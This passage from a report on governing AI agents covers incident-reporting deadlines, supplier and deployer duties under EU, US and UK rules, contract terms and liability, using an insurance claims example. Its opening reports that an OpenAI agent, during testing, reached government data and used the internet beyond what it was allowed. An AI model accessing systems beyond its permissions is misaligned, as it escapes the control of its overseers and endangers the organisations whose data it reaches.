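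Refused actions could have provided an earlier warning, because the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors such tests in real time, with an alarm for forbidden internet use. Kwon said this had allowed the company to report a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but one case doesn't show that the alarm is reliable.

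### Reporting deadlines and who must meet them

None of the following rules clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Application to the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier, to a national authority | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, or 2 for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None: the incident was outside the EU, and the high-risk rules had not started |
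| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The supplier, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code says 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably none: the incident was outside the EU, and the model was not on the market |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours after awareness | None: the portal was Australian, and OpenAI found no access to personal records |
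| Australia's data breach scheme | The organisation holding the personal information | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | Probably none, and any duty would have fallen mainly on Services Australia |
| California's 2025 law on advanced AI | Large developers, to a state office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Probably none: the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |

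OpenAI's 29 days were almost twice the AI Act's general limit and nearly six times the limit in the voluntary code. But the same incident at a European portal might not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition requires consequences such as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, which unauthorised access to aggregate statistics may not cause.

The deadlines also start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded this one. A company that monitors its agents badly could still meet every deadline, so reporting duties need to come with a duty to monitor.

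Australia may soon have stricter rules on reporting AI incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations ask officials to consider reporting requirements, without creating a duty or setting a start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, under which a regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly.

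The British insurer already has its own reporting duties. If the claims agent sends one customer's call transcript to another, the insurer must tell the UK's data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If a handler notices on Friday at 4 pm, the deadline is Monday at 4 pm. The framework should therefore name someone who can send a report at the weekend, and let that person send an incomplete report and correct it later. It should also name the person who reads warnings from outsiders. The insurer can test both arrangements in its next rehearsal by sending a mock warning to its public address on a Friday night.

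## Dividing responsibility among suppliers, deployers and users

A customer who gets the wrong sum from the claims agent will complain to the insurer, even if another company caused the mistake. A governance framework has to settle in advance which company checks what, who must pass on information and who pays for a failure. Some of this is set by law, and the companies have to agree on the rest in their contracts.

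### Following one wrong payment

Suppose instead that the insurer hired an integrator, a firm that assembles agents from other companies' models and tools, to build the claims agent. A customer sends a scanned receipt and claims £180 for a broken camera, but the agent pays £810.

The trace shows several causes. The model supplier had released an update nine days earlier, and the new version misread the handwritten sum at step 1. At step 5, the search tool ranked a more expensive camera first because a shop had paid for that position, so its price seemed to confirm the £810. Step 7 had no access to the receipt, because the integrator had designed it to use only the results of earlier steps. No handler reviewed the payment, because it was below £1,000.

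| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The new version reads some handwriting less accurately | Announced the change and kept the old version available |
| Integrator | Nothing after step 1 compares the sum with the receipt | Added a second, separate reading of the receipt |
| Tool provider | Paid listings appear first | Labelled them in the data it returns |
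| Insurer | Small payments go out without review, and nobody had tested handwriting | Asked the customer to confirm the sum before paying |
| Claimant | The claim was for £180 | Reported the extra £630 afterwards |

Nobody in the table could have foreseen the whole problem. The supplier did not know that an insurer was using its model to read receipts, and the insurer did not know that the model had become worse at reading them. Reed and colleagues consider this typical. They say an organisation that uses AI may not learn of a risk because its suppliers keep information confidential, because the company that created the risk does not know about it, or because the risk appears only when the parts work together.

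Still, the insurer could have prevented the payment without knowing anything about the model. A message asking the customer to confirm a claim for £810 would probably have caught the mistake. For unfair refusals, there is no equally simple check, so the insurer depends much more on what its suppliers tell it.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act splits most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. One company can be both. For example, if an insurer hires an integrator to build an agent and puts it into service under its own name, the insurer may count as the provider even though it wrote none of the code.

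The provider of a high-risk system must test it, document it and supply instructions. Most of the deployer's duties, such as supervising the system, require the deployer to take appropriate care. Reed and colleagues point out that the duty to suspend a system when a risk emerges is stricter, because trying to suspend it is not enough.

Companies that develop general-purpose models must also give information to the firms that build on them, but that information can be very general. In Reed and colleagues' example, a developer has to document known biases in its training data but does not have to predict how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. A supplier could therefore meet this duty without telling the integrator anything about handwritten receipts.

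Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not plan for it and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A dangerous change does not necessarily meet this test. Permission to change bank details would make the claims agent much riskier, but the agent would probably still fall outside the high-risk category. If the insurer used the same agent to set life insurance prices for customers in France, however, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if the code stayed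 the same. The original provider would then have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Deployers should therefore check the supplier's terms before using an agent for a new purpose.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a deployer the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. An insurer fine-tuning a model on its old letters would use far less.

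### US state law

American deployers face a patchwork of state laws and industry-specific rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Of the laws in that guide, Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act matters most to deployers. It covers areas such as lending, employment, healthcare and insurance, and like the EU Act, it gives developers and deployers different duties.

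Mayer Brown explains that under laws of this type, a developer may be responsible for testing, accuracy and technical documents. A deployer may have to notify affected people, explain decisions and handle requests from people exercising their legal rights. A Colorado insurer with a similar claims agent would first need to determine whether the Act covers claim refusals.

Other state laws, such as California's, mainly concern the companies that build the most advanced models. These laws may give deployers better information, but a deployer can't rely on a developer's compliance to meet its own duties.

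### The UK position

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so regulators apply their existing rules to agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how insurers treat customers, set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a statement of 24 November 2026.

A firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds or buys an AI system, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). If the FCA asks about the £810 payment, the insurer can't defend it by blaming the model supplier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and provide effective oversight. A manager would not automatically be at fault for one wrong payment, but one who approved the agent without asking whether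 anyone had tested it on handwriting might struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The FCA's powers include fining firms and banning individuals from regulated work.

A technology company may itself need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. The company has to reassess whether it needs authorisation when its product gains new functions, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains. For example, an app that only displays financial information could later begin to arrange loans.

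Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on the day of the statement. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the British version can renew car insurance and chase refunds but, unlike the American one, can't see users' bank balances. Meta says it will connect Muse to British banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

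The FCA had already published examples of good and poor practice in October. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) stresses that these create no new expectations, but a firm should be able to say who oversees a model day to day, who is ultimately accountable for it, and where its suppliers use AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had added governance only after deployment and others had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

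These expectations already affect many firms. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which reports the figure, cautions that the results describe only the participating firms. It also reports that the FCA is not yet asking for new powers over AI.

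The FCA works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In October the four published a joint statement on agents that act for consumers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". They asked businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

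On 16 November the DRCF followed this with a letter to ministers. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the regulators expect firms to approach them early, meet the rules before launch and check later product changes against them. In the letter, they also ask to hear early from businesses considering a commercial relationship with an agent provider, which would include an insurer planning to accept claims from Muse. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

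Meta has since amended its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator, and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO's William Malcolm writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that all organisations developing, deploying or integrating agents for consumers must be able to demonstrate compliance. That would cover an integrator as well as its customer. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

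### When the customer also uses an agent

A customer could soon ask an agent such as Muse to file an insurance claim. The FCA expects firms to prepare for this by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if the agent makes a mistake. Firms also have to decide whether to accept payments that an agent instructs.

The law on how to divide responsibility is unsettled. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of someone who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. The person has approved a budget but no particular purchase, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised. Responsibility might lie with the customer, the agent's developer, the payment company or the shop.

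Suppose the customer's agent enters £810 instead of £180 on a claim. The insurer's request for confirmation would be useless if the same agent answered it. The insurer could send the request through a channel that only the customer can use, such as a text message with a code, and record whether an agent or a person submitted each claim. It should not treat a claim as fraudulent just because the customer's agent made a mistake.

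The FCA advises consumers to decide whether to approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits, and to check what protection they have. This advice is sensible, but many people will not know what their agent can do. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### Contract terms that make the duties workable

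A deployer can meet its duties only if its suppliers give it the information it needs. Many contracts let a supplier update its service whenever it likes. Legal 500 warns that such terms give the supplier wide discretion over changes that affect the customer's legal position. It suggests that a contract define the agent's original permissions and require notice, testing or approval before the supplier adds a data source, connects another service or removes a confirmation step.

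The insurer needs six contract terms. The last two columns of this table are judgements about bargaining power. A small insurer will usually have to accept a large model supplier's standard contract, but it can negotiate with an integrator that wants its business.

| Term | What to ask for | From a large model supplier | From an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Dated versions, and 60 days to test a replacement | Often available, though the notice may be shorter | Realistic |
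| Access to traces | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals for every run | Partly, because the insurer can record its own calls | Realistic |
| Test evidence | Results on the insurer's kinds of claim, including failures | Usually only published reports | Realistic |
| Limits on use | A list of permitted data, systems and actions | The supplier sets its own rules, and the insurer must enforce the rest | Realistic |
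| Help in an incident | A named contact who answers at weekends | Probably only with a more expensive support plan | Realistic, within the firm's staffing |
| Liability | Payment for losses from unapproved changes and unauthorised actions | Unlikely above a low limit | Negotiable, but a small firm may be unable to pay |

A small deployer should therefore focus on negotiating its terms with the integrator and on measures it can take without anyone's permission. It can keep its own traces, choose a dated model version and rerun past claims every week.

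The terms also need to be detailed enough to use in an emergency. Legal 500 recommends agreeing on who may suspend a feature, what happens to actions in progress and which conditions the parties must meet before restoring the feature. Mayer Brown advises companies to confirm that an agent's unauthorised action, such as disclosing confidential information, would breach the contract. Otherwise a supplier could argue that its software worked as described and the agent made a bad choice.

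Contracts can restrict suppliers' use of agents too broadly. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many large buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agents at all. Such a ban would stop a supplier from using an agent to process its own invoices, even if the agent never touched the buyer's data. A better clause would forbid specific actions, such as sending an insurer's claims to another company's model.

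A deployer may recover little even under a good liability clause. Suppose the faulty update causes four overpayments of £630 a day for ten working days, a loss of £25,200. Finding the cause and writing to customers costs another £15,000. If each of the agent's 4,000 daily model calls costs a penny, the insurer pays the supplier about £10,000 over 250 working days. Software contracts commonly limit liability to a year's fees, so the insurer would recover at most £10,000 of its £40,200, and only if it could prove a breach. If the insurer reran past claims weekly and found the fault after five working days, it would avoid £12,600 in overpayments, more than it could recover under the contract.

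Insurance may cover some of the remaining loss. The FCA recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, but a policy written for attacks may not cover losses from an agent's own errors, such as misreading a receipt.

Regulators can sometimes get more from large suppliers than customers can. The ICO reported in October that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made or promised changes such as clearer information and tougher assessments of safeguards. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could also publish guidance on what organisations should obtain from their AI suppliers. A small insurer could then point to the guidance when a supplier refused to provide something it covered.

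### What outside assurance adds

An outside auditor may be able to examine a model and internal records that a supplier would never show to a small customer. One thorough audit can also serve hundreds of deployers that could not each afford their own. An outside auditor has less reason than the supplier to overlook the system's faults, although the supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor.

A certificate is much less informative than the audit behind it. Before relying on one, an approver should ask:

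- Which version did the auditor examine, and when?
- Did the auditor test the system's behaviour or only check that the company had procedures?
- Did the tests cover this use, with these tools and kinds of input?
- Who chose the tests, and which ones did the system fail?

In the camera claim, every company might have held a valid certificate. An auditor could have certified the model before the update, the search tool for data security, and the integrator for its management procedures under ISO/IEC 42001. Those certificates would not have shown that a misread sum and a paid listing could together produce a payment of £810, which only a test of complete runs could have revealed.

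A certificate also becomes less useful as the system changes. The FCA has called for "continuous, conditional assurance" of agents. A deployer can apply this by letting its approval of an agent lapse when the version in use is no longer the certified one.

Some laws now require audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026. A deployer should not assume that such an audit covers its own agent. Where the law applies to a model developer, the audit can provide evidence about the developer, but somebody still has to test the integrator's design and the insurer's payment limits. The deployer should also ask to see the findings, because it can do little with an audit it can't read.

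Companies can also commission their own audits. Mayer Brown suggests periodic reviews of deployed agents and says that auditing and testing may reduce a company's exposure to enforcement. For a small insurer, paying an outside specialist to attack its AI claims agent for a week may be more useful than buying a general certificate.

### Who should bear the loss

There are good reasons to make the deployer liable. A customer knows which insurer owes the money but can't be expected to identify a model supplier or a search company. The insurer also decided to use the agent, set the £1,000 limit and saved money by reviewing fewer claims. If it has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it has a strong reason to test the agent properly and keep that limit low.

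But a deployer can't test everything, and it often can't inspect the model at all. Suppose 200 insurers use the faulty update and each loses £25,200. Together they lose about £5 million, but each may find its own loss too small to justify suing. Even if the supplier could have prevented these losses with better testing that cost £100,000, it has little financial reason to do that testing if it pays for none of the losses. Its customers might leave, but only if they can trace their losses to the update.

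Making the supplier liable for everything would give careless deployers less reason to improve. The supplier did not choose to pay claims without review, and it can't check how each customer uses its model, so it might respond by forbidding insurance work altogether.

Existing law does not fully settle how to divide responsibility. Reed and colleagues compare an AI system to a human agent or a machine, and note that responsibility when either fails depends partly on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can hold its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. But it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help an insurer recover an overpayment.

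Reed and colleagues propose keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, while also holding other companies to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Respondents to the DRCF's consultation on consumers and AI also generally favoured shared responsibility, with a simple way for consumers to complain. This is the best of the options for the claims agent because the insurer would correct the customer's claim at once and the companies would divide the cost afterwards.

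Dividing responsibility fairly is difficult because several reasonable decisions may combine to cause one loss. Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will solve the problem, since suppliers want to protect confidential information and customers may not know what to request. British regulators may soon supervise some large suppliers directly. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be named as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly within financial regulation.

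In the meantime, the insurer and the integrator can tie payment to events they can prove from a trace, which avoids arguments over percentages. The integrator could pay for losses that occur between an unapproved change and the day it reports that change. The insurer could pay for any loss caused by its raising a payment limit or ignoring an alert. Both should keep a copy of the trace so that neither has to rely on the other's records in a dispute.
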